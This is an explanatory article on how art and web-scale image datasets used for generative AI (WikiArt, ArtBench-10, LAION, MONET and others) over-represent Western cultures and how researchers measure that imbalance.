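# Cultural representativeness of art and image datasets used in generative AI

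## What it means for an image dataset to represent the world's cultures

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. Developers train it on millions or billions of pictures with accompanying text, mostly gathered from the web, which does not cover the world's cultures evenly. In *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) released an open training set of 103.8 million images and used an AI model to label the cultural origin of about 5 million of them. European and North American contexts dominated the labelled images. Studies often call such material Western, meaning that it comes from Europe or from countries settled mainly by Europeans. The term is vague, and it is unclear whether it includes Argentina or Poland.

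Researchers worry about four harms. First, a culture can be absent. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) found that five open models, including FLUX.1 schnell (2024) and HiDream-I1-Dev (2025), default to scenes that look American when a prompt names no country. Second, a culture can appear as a stereotype, as in the same tests, which produced pictures of Kenya centered on wildlife. Third, the details can be wrong, as they were for Korean clothing in those tests. Fourth, a community may object that a developer used its designs or ceremonies without asking, even if the pictures are accurate.

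### How a text-to-image model learns from captions

Most current models work by diffusion. During training, software takes an image, compresses it into a smaller grid of numbers and mixes in random noise. A neural network receives the noisy version along with the caption, the text paired with that image, and predicts what to remove. The software compares the prediction with the right answer, adjusts the network slightly, and repeats this across the whole collection. To make a new picture, the finished model starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

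A model learns from captions which words go with which visual patterns. If every photograph of an agbada, a wide-sleeved robe that Yoruba men wear, has the caption "man in a blue robe", the model can learn what the garment looks like and still fail to generate it when a user types "agbada".

Because the network cannot use words directly, a text encoder first converts them into an embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image, and similar items have similar numbers. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), represents images and texts in the same embedding space. OpenAI trained it on 400 million image and text pairs. Training moves each image's embedding towards that of its own text and away from those of other images' texts. The cosine of the angle between an image's embedding u and a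 text's embedding v, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), then serves as a score for how well the image fits the text.

Early text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 used CLIP-style text encoders. Later models moved to a text model called T5 and most recently to general language models (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *i1*). Dataset builders also use CLIP to decide which images to keep. For *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) discarded image-text pairs that CLIP scored below 0.28 for English and below 0.26 for other languages, which removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. Pictures of things that were rare in CLIP's training data would probably score badly, in which case the gaps in one dataset would carry over into the next.

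A curated art dataset, such as WikiArt, consists of individually chosen digitised artworks, with labels for artist, style and date that researchers can count. Software automatically gathers the images and captions for a web-scale dataset, such as LAION-5B, which has 5.85 billion pairs. The captions are mostly alt-text, the description in a web page's code that screen readers read to blind visitors. Nobody has looked at more than a small fraction of the dataset, and researchers have to infer its cultural make-up from the caption, the web address or the image.

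### From the collection to the picture

Cultural imbalance can enter during source collection, filtering, training, or prompting, and in the generated image itself. *MONET* reports how many images filtering removes. Aubin and colleagues started from 2.9 billion raw image-text pairs. They left out the non-English part of LAION-5B, arguing that translation gives better multilingual coverage than noisy alt-text. Translating an English caption into Hindi may improve language coverage, but it adds none of the pictures found on Hindi pages. From their two largest sources, which held more than 2.8 billion images, they dropped small images and those that scored below 5 on an aesthetic filter, a model that rates how attractive an image is. About 91 million images remained, or roughly 3%.

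Developers now commonly replace the captions too. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists relabelling by vision-language models, which take in an image and answer in text, among the practices behind current systems. For *GPIC*, Chandrasegaran, Sargent and colleagues (2026) had such a model caption all 100 million training images, because the text that comes with a web image is often missing or has little to do with it. The new captions describe more of the scene but can leave out proper names. One of the published samples describes "a dark stone marker with carved characters" near some hydrangeas but mentions no script, country or tradition, though the photographer's own title might have. In *Nucleus-Image* (2026), when the web text fits the image moderately well by CLIP's score, the captioning model rewrites it with the original in view, so a proper name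 may be kept.

Training changes the proportions found in a collection. Developers weight their sources, and Zeng and colleagues found that drawing the same number of images from each dataset, whatever its size, was a strong default for mixing curated collections. The network can also exaggerate imbalances in the data. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, cite a 2024 study of Stable Diffusion in which the prompt "engineer" produced about 10% women, compared with 25% in the training data. They also suspect that the compression step may discard the fine detail of rare cultural artefacts, such as a garment or a type of pottery tied to a particular culture, before the network can learn it.

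A language model often expands a user's short prompt into a longer one before the image is generated, because image models trained on long captions do worse on short prompts. What it adds also affects the image. The developers of most leading models do not disclose their training data, so outsiders can study little besides prompts and images.

### What studies count when they count culture

Culture has no unit of measurement, so every study measures a proxy for it. *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 27 studies of generative AI and sorted their proxies into demographic ones such as nationality, material ones such as food and clothing, and non-material ones such as festivals. Demographic proxies were the most common. In research on language models, by contrast, *CultureMINE* (2026) found that 72.8% of the papers it surveyed used language as the main proxy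 and 22.2% used geography.

Counting by country is convenient because population figures and many other statistics come by country. Another reason, which *CulturalFrames* (2025) adopts, is that people within a country share a good deal of cultural knowledge and many everyday norms. But nations are political units and not culturally uniform, as Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) note in *Culture is Not Trivia*. The Sámi, for example, live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia. A count by country records a photograph of Sámi dress under Norway, which makes Norway look better covered, and has no separate category for the Sámi or for diasporas.

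A caption's language is an unreliable guide to the culture an image comes from. The Spanish captions in LAION-5B could come from Spain, Peru or Texas, and much of what Indians and Nigerians put online is in English. Zhou and colleagues add that a language label usually refers to a standard variety, which hides the language's regional and minority forms.

Researchers can count artworks by the artist's nationality. This works tolerably for painters with biographies, but it misplaces artists who emigrated and leaves out the unnamed makers of most textiles, masks and pots. Artistic tradition is closer to what people usually mean by the culture of an artwork, and it can group Persian miniatures from Iran, Central Asia and India. But the labels are uneven. A list of styles may split a few decades of French painting into Impressionism, Fauvism and Cubism while giving the sculpture of a whole continent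 a single entry. Museum departments are convenient categories because the records already exist, but they reflect how a museum divided its holdings. A department of Islamic art, for example, can contain both a Spanish bowl and an Indian manuscript page.

People also disagree about what a proxy for culture should represent. In a survey across several countries, *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) found that Europeans tended to define "culture" through categories such as music, art, literature and history. Answers from Asia included nation, ancestors and heritage, while those from sub-Saharan Africa centred on language and practices. Counting artworks therefore fits the European answers more closely than the others.

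### Representativeness, diversity and coverage

After choosing a stand-in, researchers still have to define what would make a dataset good. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace more than a century of argument over the word "representative" and conclude that it has no single precise meaning. They also show that no sample can match its population in every respect, because nobody can check every variable, let alone every combination.

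Here, representativeness means how closely the shares of cultures in a dataset match a stated reference distribution. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) call a sample that matches in this way a miniature of the population. Coverage, which they compare to Noah's Ark, means that every relevant group is included, in whatever proportion. Diversity is the variety within the dataset itself, with no outside target. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard examined 108 papers that introduced datasets at a large machine-learning conference in 2021 and found that 61% appealed to coverage and 14% to the miniature.

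An invented dataset of 1,000 images shows how much these can differ. Of the images, 700 are European or North American (meaning the United States and Canada), 200 are Asian, 50 are African and 50 are from elsewhere. The table compares the dataset with three reference distributions. The population figures are rounded, and the shares of digitised artworks are assumed.

| Region | Images in the dataset | Equal shares | World population | Digitised artworks (assumed) |
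|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and North America | 700 | 250 | 140 | 800 |
| Asia | 200 | 250 | 590 | 120 |
| Africa | 50 | 250 | 185 | 30 |
| Elsewhere | 50 | 250 | 85 | 50 |
| Images to swap for a perfect match | | 450 | 560 | 100 |

The last row is half the sum of the absolute differences in each column. The same set of images is used in all three comparisons. Africa has a fifth of the images it would have under equal shares, and Asia is only slightly short. Compared with world population, Asia has the largest shortfall, with 200 images where 590 would be proportionate. Compared with the assumed stock of digitised artworks, Africa and Asia each have about 1.7 times their share, and Europe and North America have too few.

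Which of these columns to use depends on the purpose of the comparison. Smith and colleagues find the same difference in purpose in fairness research, where some studies aim for equal shares and others for real-world proportions. The stock of digitised artworks is a sensible reference for judging whether a compiler selected fairly from the available material, but a poor one for judging whether the dataset serves the world, because the stock reflects earlier decisions about what to collect and photograph.

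Ranking by diversity gives yet another order. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard measure diversity by entropy, −Σ s log s, where s is the share of each group. With natural logarithms, e raised to the power of the entropy gives an effective number of groups, which is 4 when four regions have equal shares. The invented dataset scores 2.4. A perfect miniature of world population scores only 3.0, because Asia's share is so large. A perfect miniature of the assumed art stock scores 2.0, so matching that reference would make the dataset less diverse. Coverage is complete in every column because each region has at least one image, and it would still be complete if all 50 African images showed Cape Town.

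### Claiming diversity and measuring it

Dataset makers often skip these choices. *Position: Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (Zhao, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 135 image and text datasets whose makers presented them as more diverse. The makers explicitly justified the need for diverse data in only 52.9% of cases. In 48.5% of cases, they tested the dataset by a model's performance on it, which can improve for reasons unrelated to diversity.

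Zhao and colleagues propose a remedy from measurement theory in the social sciences. The dataset's maker first defines the property, then picks observable indicators for it, and then checks whether the measurement is reliable and valid. For the 1,000 images, the maker would state that "diverse" refers to the region a scene shows, and explain who assigned the regions and on what evidence. A second collection by the same method should give similar shares. The result should also agree with an independent measure of regional diversity, and should not depend on unrelated properties such as the time of day in the photographs. Zhao and colleagues also reject the common assumption that larger datasets are more diverse. A million images in the same proportions as the invented thousand would still have an effective 2.4 regions.

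Zhao and colleagues use the Segment Anything dataset of 11 million images as a case study, partly because it is clearly documented. Its makers claimed geographic diversity and inferred each image's country with software that picks place names out of captions. That software can confuse the country of Georgia with the US state, and even a correct country label hides differences within the country. The makers published the distribution of countries, but Zhao and colleagues wanted a further check, such as whether the objects in the pictures vary from region to region.

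The Vendi score is one way to measure diversity without fixed labels. It compares the embeddings of a dataset's items to calculate the effective number of distinct items. It needs no list of countries, but it misses differences that the embedding model fails to capture. If the model gives a Korean hanbok and a Japanese kimono nearly identical embeddings, a dataset with both will score hardly higher than a dataset with one. Zhao and colleagues therefore advise computing such scores in several embedding spaces, chosen to suit the kind of diversity that the dataset's maker claims.

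## WikiArt and the collections behind art datasets

Curated art datasets are far smaller than web-scale ones. WikiArt, the best known, has about 81,400 works, less than a thousandth as many images as *MONET*, so on its own it can hardly determine what a current text-to-image model produces. But researchers trained early art generators on it and still use it to study style. The museums and websites that supply art datasets presumably also supply much of the art on the wider web.

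### What WikiArt contains

WikiArt is a website where volunteers upload pictures of artworks. According to *The ArtBench Dataset* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the works come from museums, universities, town halls and other civic buildings in more than 100 countries, and each uploader is responsible for a work's authenticity. Art held in many countries is not necessarily varied, since museums also collect foreign works. The National Museum of Western Art in Tokyo, for example, owns paintings by Monet. As Ashton (2026) points out in *Style or Signature?*, volunteers rather than experts also label the works, and the best-known artists in each movement are those that past institutions chose to collect, exhibit and digitise.

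Most researchers work with a copy of WikiArt from about 2015, which sorts the works into 27 styles. These follow the textbook movements of Western art history, from the Early Renaissance through Baroque and Impressionism to Pop Art. The one exception is ukiyo-e, a Japanese art form consisting mostly of woodblock prints. *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks* (2026), which tested style classifiers on WikiArt, notes that centuries of East Asian ink painting share this label. Mughal and Persian miniatures have no label.

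*The Shape of Art History in the Eyes of the Machine* (Elgammal, Mazzone and colleagues, 2018) lists the number of images per style, with some small styles merged and sculpture and photography excluded. Of the 76,921 paintings, 1,167 (1.5%) are ukiyo-e and 13,060 are Impressionist, about eleven times as many. These shares are approximate, because Elgammal and colleagues found the style labels noisy and discarded the whole Symbolism class after finding works from many other styles in it.

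Published counts of the artists in the collection also differ. *Large-scale Classification of Fine-Art Paintings* (2015), an early study of the dataset, gives 1,119, and Elgammal and colleagues repeat that number. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) attributes nearly the same images to 128 known artists. Pancaroglu (2020), in *Artist, Style and Year Classification Using Face Recognition and Clustering*, gives 2,148 artists in one paragraph and 1,119 in another.

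The lowest figure probably comes from the way one popular copy stores its labels. That copy, *wikiart*, offered by the user gigant on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, has 81,444 images and 129 artist classes. One class is "Unknown Artist", which leaves 128. The "Unknown Artist" class presumably includes works by known painters who have no class of their own. The highest figure is harder to explain. Pancaroglu dropped 11 of the 27 styles and still reported 1,382 artists, while other papers give 1,119 for the whole collection, so the counts must use different methods. Pancaroglu read artists' names from the image files, where one painter may appear under several spellings.

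The discrepancy matters for measuring the dataset's cultural make-up by its artists' nationalities. An audit using the Hugging Face labels would cover only 128 artists. If those are the painters with the most works, the audit would miss less famous painters who might come from other countries.

### Balancing the styles, or dropping one

Liao and colleagues built ArtBench-10 in 2022 to give researchers a cleaner set of artworks for training and testing image generators. They chose ten styles and took 6,000 images of each, mostly from WikiArt. To keep a few prolific painters from dominating a style, they made each artwork less likely to be selected the more works its artist had in the pool. They also removed near-duplicates and poor-quality images.

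Ukiyo-e is one of ArtBench-10's ten equally sized styles, so it makes up 10% of the images, compared with 1.5% of the 2015 copy of WikiArt. To find enough good images, Liao and colleagues used a separate database of Japanese prints, taking works held by four American museums: the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston, the Minneapolis Institute of Art and the Fine Arts Museums of San Francisco. The other nine styles are all Western. ArtBench-10 is perfectly representative if the reference distribution is equal shares for the ten chosen styles, but matching world population would require nearly 60% of the images to come from Asia.

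Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset is "heavily biased" towards European, modern North American and East Asian art. They attribute the bias to the databases they drew on and say they want to add works from Asia, Africa, South America and Oceania. Their documentation also states that the dataset underrepresents Indigenous artefacts, and that the only information it keeps about who made a work is the artist's name.

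In *Color Through Time* (November 2026), Forni, Darmon and Benzaquen used WikiArt to trace how the colours of paintings changed over six centuries. They left out sculpture, as well as drawings and sketches, which would have biased the results towards grey. They also removed ukiyo-e works because they considered the tradition, materials and techniques too different for a single chronology. This left 69,486 paintings in 26 movements, all Western, although ukiyo-e was the only style label removed.

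This is a reasonable choice for their question, and they put the word "Western" in the title. Elgammal and colleagues were less careful. They trained neural networks to recognise 20 styles, without using dates in training, and found that the networks arranged the paintings in a smooth order by date. They presented this as a finding about "art history", but 98.5% of the images carried Western style labels, so it is a finding about Western painting since the fifteenth century. Chinese or Indian painting may or may not fall into a similar order.

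The art historian Amanda Wasielewski has criticised the idea behind such claims, that a "universal" art dataset can stand for art as a whole. *BOOST* (Vijendran, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training painting classifiers with unbalanced data, describes a bias towards certain media and places, which comes from what is accessible and who has a stake in the collection. If that is right, a larger scrape of the same websites would not help much, because the accessible works would still be of the same kinds. Whether it is right depends on what the museums and reference sites hold.

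### What American museums hold

Museum catalogues rarely record an artist's background, so Topaz, Klingenberg and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity of artists in major U.S. museums*, paid people to look it up. They downloaded 186,657 records from the online catalogues of 18 museums and randomly sampled records from each museum, for a total of 11,522. At least five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, researched the artist in each record, starting from the museum's page. The workers reported the artist's gender, ethnicity, national origin and year of birth, and rated their confidence in each answer as 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

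The researchers then combined the answers into scores. For gender, "man" counted as −1 and "woman" as +1, each multiplied by the worker's confidence. They accepted a result only if at least three workers had answered and the average was at least 0.65 from zero. For the artist Bai Yiluo, three workers answered "man" with full confidence and one answered "woman" with low confidence. The average was (−1 − 1 − 1 + 1/3) / 4 = −0.67, just far enough from zero for the researchers to record the artist as a man. They scored ethnicity in much the same way, on a scale from 0 to 1.

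Topaz and colleagues discarded 12% of the answers because eight very active workers had apparently submitted junk. They also researched 374 records themselves and disagreed with the workers' results on only one. The workers had labelled Rirkrit Tiravanija, whose parents are Thai, as Hispanic, probably because the artist was born in Buenos Aires. The method therefore seems accurate for artists with a clear result. It reached a clear result less often for women, so their true share may be slightly higher than the estimate.

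Of the artists, 85.4% were white, 9.0% Asian, 2.8% Hispanic or Latino and 1.2% Black, and 87.4% were men. Ethnicity is a rough guide to culture, since a Black painter from Chicago and one from Lagos fall in the same group. The geographic results are more relevant here. 44.6% of the artists came from North America, 44.0% from Europe, 8.7% from Asia and the Pacific, 2.1% from Latin America and the Caribbean, 0.4% from Africa and 0.1% from West Asia.

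The scarcity of surviving names from earlier centuries and distant places cannot fully explain this imbalance. Among North American artists born in 1945 or later, 91.7% were white, compared with 78.6% of working American artists in a census survey. The real gap is probably larger, because the survey's white category includes many Hispanic artists. The Art Institute of Chicago and the museum at the Rhode Island School of Design have collections that are similar in region and period, yet 90.4% of the artists in the first were white, compared with 78.2% in the second. Some of the imbalance therefore seems to come from what each museum chose to buy or accept.

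Topaz and colleagues counted only individual artists whom the catalogue identifies, which is a large limitation. This excluded records such as "North American Indian" and most of the 85,000 works from Egypt, the Near East, Greece, Italy and other areas in the Museum of Fine Arts in Boston. The study also gave an artist with one drawing in storage the same weight as an artist with a whole gallery. The 85% is therefore the share of identified artists who are white, not the share of museum objects that white people made, which must be lower in a museum with large ancient or Asian collections. The restriction to identified artists is less of a flaw for art datasets, because a compiler who wants an artist's name for every image will leave out the same works.

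### What Wikipedia covers

Wikipedia and its sister sites are another major source. The image archive Wikimedia Commons provides free pictures of artworks, and the database Wikidata provides their labels. *Representation of Non-Western Cultural Knowledge on Wikipedia* (Ahmed and Poulter, 2021) compares the coverage of 100 Western artists with that of 100 non-Western ones, and does the same for two lists of 100 masterpieces. It classes Russia, Eastern Europe and Australasia as Western, but not the Indigenous peoples of Western countries.

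| What they measured | Western | Non-Western | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on the artists, all languages | 7,808 | 1,621 | 5 |
| Length of those articles, in bytes | 107 million | 15 million | 7 |
| Wikipedia articles on the masterpieces | 2,570 | 165 | 16 |
| Length of those articles, in bytes | 25 million | 1.4 million | 18 |
| Wikimedia Commons files on the artists | 185,509 | 8,980 | 21 |

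Wikidata was somewhat more even, with nearly four times as many statements about the Western artists and nine times as many about the Western masterpieces. But only 34 of the 100 non-Western masterpieces had a Wikidata entry. The last row of the table matters most for an image dataset, and it has the largest gap. Volunteers can upload any number of pictures of Leonardo's work, whereas articles are customarily kept below a certain length.

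The imbalance extends beyond English Wikipedia, which was among the more balanced of the large editions, with 4 times as much text on the Western artists as on the non-Western ones. The Japanese edition had 8 times as much and the Thai edition 42 times as much. Urdu was one of the few editions with more text on the non-Western artists.

The exact ratios depend on the two lists of artists, which Ahmed and Poulter could not compile in the same way. For the Western list, they started with 78 names from English Wikipedia's list of essential topics, which had only three non-Western artists: Hokusai, Diego Rivera and Frida Kahlo. They found the other non-Western artists through other lists, magazine rankings, national honours and interviews with experts, and had to judge for themselves who was of comparable stature. A Western list that starts from Wikipedia's selection will tend to favour artists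 with long articles, but different choices would hardly remove a gap of 21 to 1. Individual pairs are just as lopsided. Michelangelo, who painted the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel, has articles in 198 languages, while Syed Kasim Gubari, the master calligrapher behind the ceiling of Istanbul's Blue Mosque, has short articles in four.

When non-Western art does reach these sites, it often comes through Western institutions. Ahmed and Poulter looked for organisations that had shared Islamic calligraphy on Wikimedia Commons and found four in the United States and the National Library of Israel, but none in the Islamic world. ArtBench-10's Japanese prints were collected in a similar way. In such cases, American curators have chosen which examples of a tradition people see.

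Newer AI tools can have the same gaps. *ArtSeek* (2025), a system that answers questions about artworks, looks up information in a collection of English Wikipedia articles. This helps even with works that the underlying model does not recognise, but only if the collection includes them, so the system may do worse on traditions that Wikipedia covers poorly.

### Why counting paintings by named artists favours Europe

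Traditions differ in which arts they value most. Ahmed and Poulter note that large easel paintings ranked highest in Europe, while calligraphy was among the highest arts in the Islamic world, textiles and miniatures in Persia, and decorative and applied arts in Japan. Many of the makers of these works, particularly outside the West, are anonymous. In a later article, *Study examines cultural leanings of Wikimedia projects' visual art coverage*, Poulter and Ahmed apply the point to a Wikidata project that has catalogued more than 600,000 paintings. They admire the project but consider its focus on paintings, usually by named artists, to be in itself a bias towards European culture.

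Suppose two traditions each left 1,000 works of equal merit. The first tradition's works include 600 paintings by known artists. The second's are mostly textiles, calligraphy and carvings, with only 50 such paintings. A compiler who takes every painting with an artist's name, with no preference for either tradition, ends up with 650 images, 92% of them from the first.

Museums have often applied a similar filter before anyone compiles a dataset. *A Dataset for Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction* (2026), a collection of art descriptions from mostly Western museums, includes few coins, weapons, tools or carved carts, because their beauty is tied to their use and museum categories favour painting and sculpture. The dataset also relies heavily on English translations, which blur distinctions that matter to specialists.

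### The effect on early generators

In 2019 a web app called AI Portraits became popular for turning selfies into Renaissance-style paintings. Its developers had trained it on about 45,000 Renaissance portraits, mostly of white people, and users noticed that it lightened dark skin. Srinivasan and Uchino (2021), in *Biases in Generative Art*, reproduce a portrait of the actress Tessa Thompson in which her skin is visibly paler than in the original photograph. In two of their ten case studies, they explain the app's failure with causal diagrams, in which points represent factors and arrows represent influences.

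Their reasoning is easiest to follow with another of their cases, the French illustrator Gustave Doré. X is the artist and Z is the artwork. A style model should learn P(Z | do(X = Doré)), the range of works that result from Doré being the artist, apart from any other factors that coincide with it. A third variable, S, equals 1 if a work enters the training set and 0 if it does not. In the causal diagram, everything that affects whether a work gets in has an arrow into S. The training set contains no works with S = 0, so the model can only learn P(Z | X = Doré, S = 1), the range of Doré's works that somebody selected.

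An artist's body of work can differ widely from the part of it in a dataset. ArtGAN, a 2017 generator trained on WikiArt, produced greyish pictures for Doré, and its developers took this as a sign that it had learned the artist's preferences. Srinivasan and Uchino object that most of the Doré images in the training data were engravings, while Doré also made colourful paintings. To use invented numbers, if Doré had left 60 grey engravings and 40 colourful paintings, 60% of his works would be grey. In a dataset of only his engravings, the share would be 100%, and adding more engravings would not correct it.

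Sometimes other information can repair the damage. If a compiler had kept one in ten engravings and every painting, and recorded this, a researcher could reweight the works. Srinivasan and Uchino use a formal test for when such a repair is possible. Call the other known factors, such as the genre and the material, Y. The test has four conditions:

1. The factors in Y that the artist does not influence must account for every indirect connection between artist and artwork, such as a movement that shaped both.
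2. Once those factors and the artist are fixed, the factors that the artist does influence must carry no further information about the artwork.
3. Once the artist and all of Y are fixed, knowing whether a work was selected must carry no further information about what it looks like.
4. Researchers must have measured all of these factors.

The third condition fails if there is a direct arrow between Z and S, meaning that a work's appearance affects whether it is included. The artist's effect on the artwork is then not identifiable from the dataset, because there is no factor between Z and S to hold fixed.

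In their first case study of AI Portraits, Srinivasan and Uchino let X stand for the portraits in the training set and Z for the portraits that the app generates, and draw arrows from both to S, which represents selection into the dataset. The arrow from Z is odd because the app generated its portraits after its developers had selected the training set, so those portraits could not have affected the selection. The diagram in their second case study of the app makes more sense because Z is an existing artwork, and the kind of artwork it is affects whether it enters the dataset. Portraits of dark-skinned sitters rarely entered the app's dataset, so the model had little evidence of how a Renaissance painter would have painted such a face.

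This explanation is plausible, but the case studies do not test it. They show that these failures can happen but not how often, because Srinivasan and Uchino picked a few striking images. The case studies also cannot separate the effect of the training data from other causes, such as the design of the model or the lighting in a selfie. To isolate the effect of the data, a developer would have to retrain the same model on more varied portraits and compare the results. The diagrams are also assumptions, and Srinivasan and Uchino say that other experts might draw them differently.

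Some of the comparisons are also loosely controlled. In a test of GoART, a photo app, the "Expressionism" filter gave a red tint to the face in a painting by the Black folk artist Clementine Hunter, but hardly changed the face of a pale Renaissance sculpture. The first picture shows a flat painted figure and the second a carved head, so they differ in more than skin colour.

Ukiyo-e is the only non-Western art in the ten cases, because there were so few AI applications for any other. Its case shows that a model can be credited with learning a tradition when it has learned little more than the colour of the paper. ArtGAN's developers said that it had learned the style, and their evidence was that its pictures were yellowish, like the prints. Srinivasan and Uchino reply that ukiyo-e is better known for exaggerated foreshortening, asymmetrical design, flat areas of colour and figures cut off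 by the edge of the picture. They could find none of these in the generated images.

Other researchers who trained models on such data expected the same limits. *AI-based artistic representation of emotions from EEG signals* (Riccio, Bergaust and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that turned recordings of brain activity into paintings. Its generator, StyleGAN2-ADA (2020), learned from WikiArt Emotions, a set of artworks that people had labelled with feelings. Riccio and colleagues wrote that because most of the artists were Western, the pictures would "inevitably follow the aesthetic norms of western arts". They did not measure this, but a model that learns only from one small collection has no obvious source of other norms. Current text-to-image models also learn from millions of other pictures, so these early failures are weak evidence of how they would behave.

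### Datasets that widen the range

Researchers have also built datasets with more art from outside the Western canon. KaoKore, which consists of faces cropped from premodern Japanese artworks, is useful for studying Japanese art and can fill a gap in a larger mixture. Vijendran and colleagues used it to test a training method that shows a classifier more examples from rare classes, and reached 84.4% accuracy. However, KaoKore's labels describe the gender and social status of the person shown, so its rare classes are uncommon kinds of figures within Japanese art. Better results on KaoKore do not show that the method would help a neglected culture in a mixed dataset.

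EmoArt, which researchers in Taiwan released in 2025, is broader. It has 132,664 images in 56 styles, including Chinese ink painting, Korean art and shin-hanga, a twentieth-century revival of Japanese printmaking. The researchers intended it for training models that generate pictures for art therapy, so each image needed an emotion label. They used GPT-4 (2023) to choose the labels from a list of 12 emotions, and reported that people agreed with 91.5% of the labels.

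The data scientist Nastassia Shaveika examined GPT-4's emotion labels in *AI, Orientalism, and “Calm” Art*, an article in the data visualisation magazine *Nightingale*. The model had labelled 56% of all the works "calm", including a fifteenth-century fresco of a funeral. It gave the same label to 89.4% of the Chinese ink paintings, which include battle scenes and political satire as well as landscapes, and labelled only 0.2% of them "excited". The labels for Western movements such as Social Realism and Surrealism were far more varied. Shaveika argues that the model applied Western categories of emotion to Eastern art. Traditional Chinese criticism, for example, values *qiyun shengdong*, roughly the resonance of spirit and the movement of life, and none of the 12 labels comes close to it.

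Shaveika then gave 23 works to GPT-4 and to four models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. All five called the Eastern works "calm" more often than the Western ones. When Shaveika told the models not to default to "calm", GPT-4 changed 11 of its 23 answers, so its labels depended heavily on the wording of the request. The test in Nightingale is small and lacks labels from viewers who grew up with these traditions, which would settle the matter. Those viewers might also find most ink paintings calm. Shaveika also chose "calm" for a misty mountain landscape attributed to Li Gonglin.

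Even so, the labels would affect a generator trained on them. Almost no Chinese ink paintings in EmoArt are labeled "excited", so a model trained on the dataset would probably produce a Western-style image when asked for an exciting picture. For many prompts, the added images would have little influence on the output.

Style and period labels raise a similar objection. In a study of art movements, Ashton left Frida Kahlo out of Surrealism because Kahlo rejected the label and many critics see her work as closer to folk art or magic realism. Ashton admits that this defensible decision removed one of the few artists in the movement whose work did not centre on the West. *Uncertainty-Aware Art-Historical Dating with Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty with dates. A model trained mostly on one canon may date a work from another tradition by that canon's timeline, as if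 art everywhere had passed through the same stages.

WikiArt's own description traces its genres to a hierarchy that Europeans had developed by the seventeenth century, with history painting and portraits at the top and landscape and still life at the bottom. In China, landscapes with calligraphy were among the most esteemed works. A volunteer who uploads one to WikiArt can label it "landscape", but none of the ten genres that researchers commonly use would record the calligraphy.

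## Which countries the images in LAION, DataComp and Conceptual Captions come from

In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used place names in captions to work out where the images in three widely used web-scale datasets come from, since these datasets have no labels like WikiArt's to count. The first, Re-LAION-2B-en, is the English part of LAION-5B, reissued after a safety review. DataComp-1B, like LAION, comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Google gathered the smaller Conceptual Captions 12M with its own software.

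These datasets are a few years old, but developers still use them. Aubin and colleagues took about half of *MONET*'s images from LAION's English part (46.3 million) and Conceptual Captions (6.2 million).

### From a caption to a country

Basu and colleagues chose 20 things that appear often in such datasets and exist nearly everywhere. Nine are buildings or rooms, such as houses, hotels, kitchens and toilets, and six are landscapes, such as beaches and valleys. The other five are cars, roads, flags, jewellery and wedding dresses. They avoided broad categories such as food and festivals, which take different forms in different cultures. For each thing, they sampled up to a million captions from each English dataset, all containing the word for it.

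They then processed each caption and its image in four steps:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025), copies out the main place that the caption mentions, or answers "no" if there is none.
2. Software finds the ten closest matches in GeoNames, a database of place names and their countries.
3. The language model reads the caption again, together with the matches, and names a country.
4. A classifier checks whether the image shows the thing in question, and the researchers discard the pair if it does not.

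One caption in the sample advertises a four-bedroom house for rent in Ntinda. The model extracts "Ntinda" and uses the database to help place this suburb of Kampala in Uganda. A caption that mentions Cambridge is harder to place because the database lists places called Cambridge in both Britain and the United States without indicating which is more likely, so the model has to use the rest of the caption.

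The image itself must be checked because a caption with the word "house" may belong to a picture of the people who live there. To build the classifier, the researchers collected about 600 images of each thing from 17 world regions and four income groups. Three crowd workers judged every image, and the researchers trained a simple classifier on the CLIP embeddings and the majority votes. It reached an F1 score of 0.88, where 1 would mean no false alarms and no misses, compared with 0.69 for CLIP alone.

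### How accurate the method is

Basu and colleagues tested the caption-reading steps on 5,000 LAION captions that they had labelled by hand. Of the countries the method predicted, 91% were right (precision), and it found the right country for 93% of the captions that had a location (recall). Geoparsepy, an older tool that matches text to a map database, had a precision of 80% and a recall of 67%.

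The researchers also tested the method on 1,665 Wikipedia sentences about places in ten countries with small economies, including Botswana, Tajikistan and Tuvalu. They did this because a method that failed to recognise small African towns would produce the kind of imbalance they wanted to measure. The method's precision was 0.95 and its recall was 0.91, compared with 0.67 and 0.65 for Geoparsepy.

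In a third test, the researchers inserted about 57,000 place names from around the world into real captions, and the method scored 0.97 and 0.91. These scores somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the names came from GeoNames, the database that the method consults. The method's accuracy also comes mostly from the language model, since GPT-4 (2023) scored 0.93 on both measures on the hand-labelled captions without any database. But errors of this size are far too small to explain the differences the researchers found between countries.

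### The countries that dominate

Across the three datasets, the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 48.0% of the captions with an identifiable country. African countries account for 3.8% and South American countries for 1.8%. In Re-LAION, 15 countries account for 77.2% of these captions, and the figures for the other two datasets are slightly lower.

Twelve of the top 15 countries are the same in all three datasets. Re-LAION and DataComp draw on the same web archive, so their agreement is weaker confirmation. *MONET* (Aubin et al.) leaves out DataComp because it overlaps so heavily with the other sources. Conceptual Captions is more independent, and its profile is similar.

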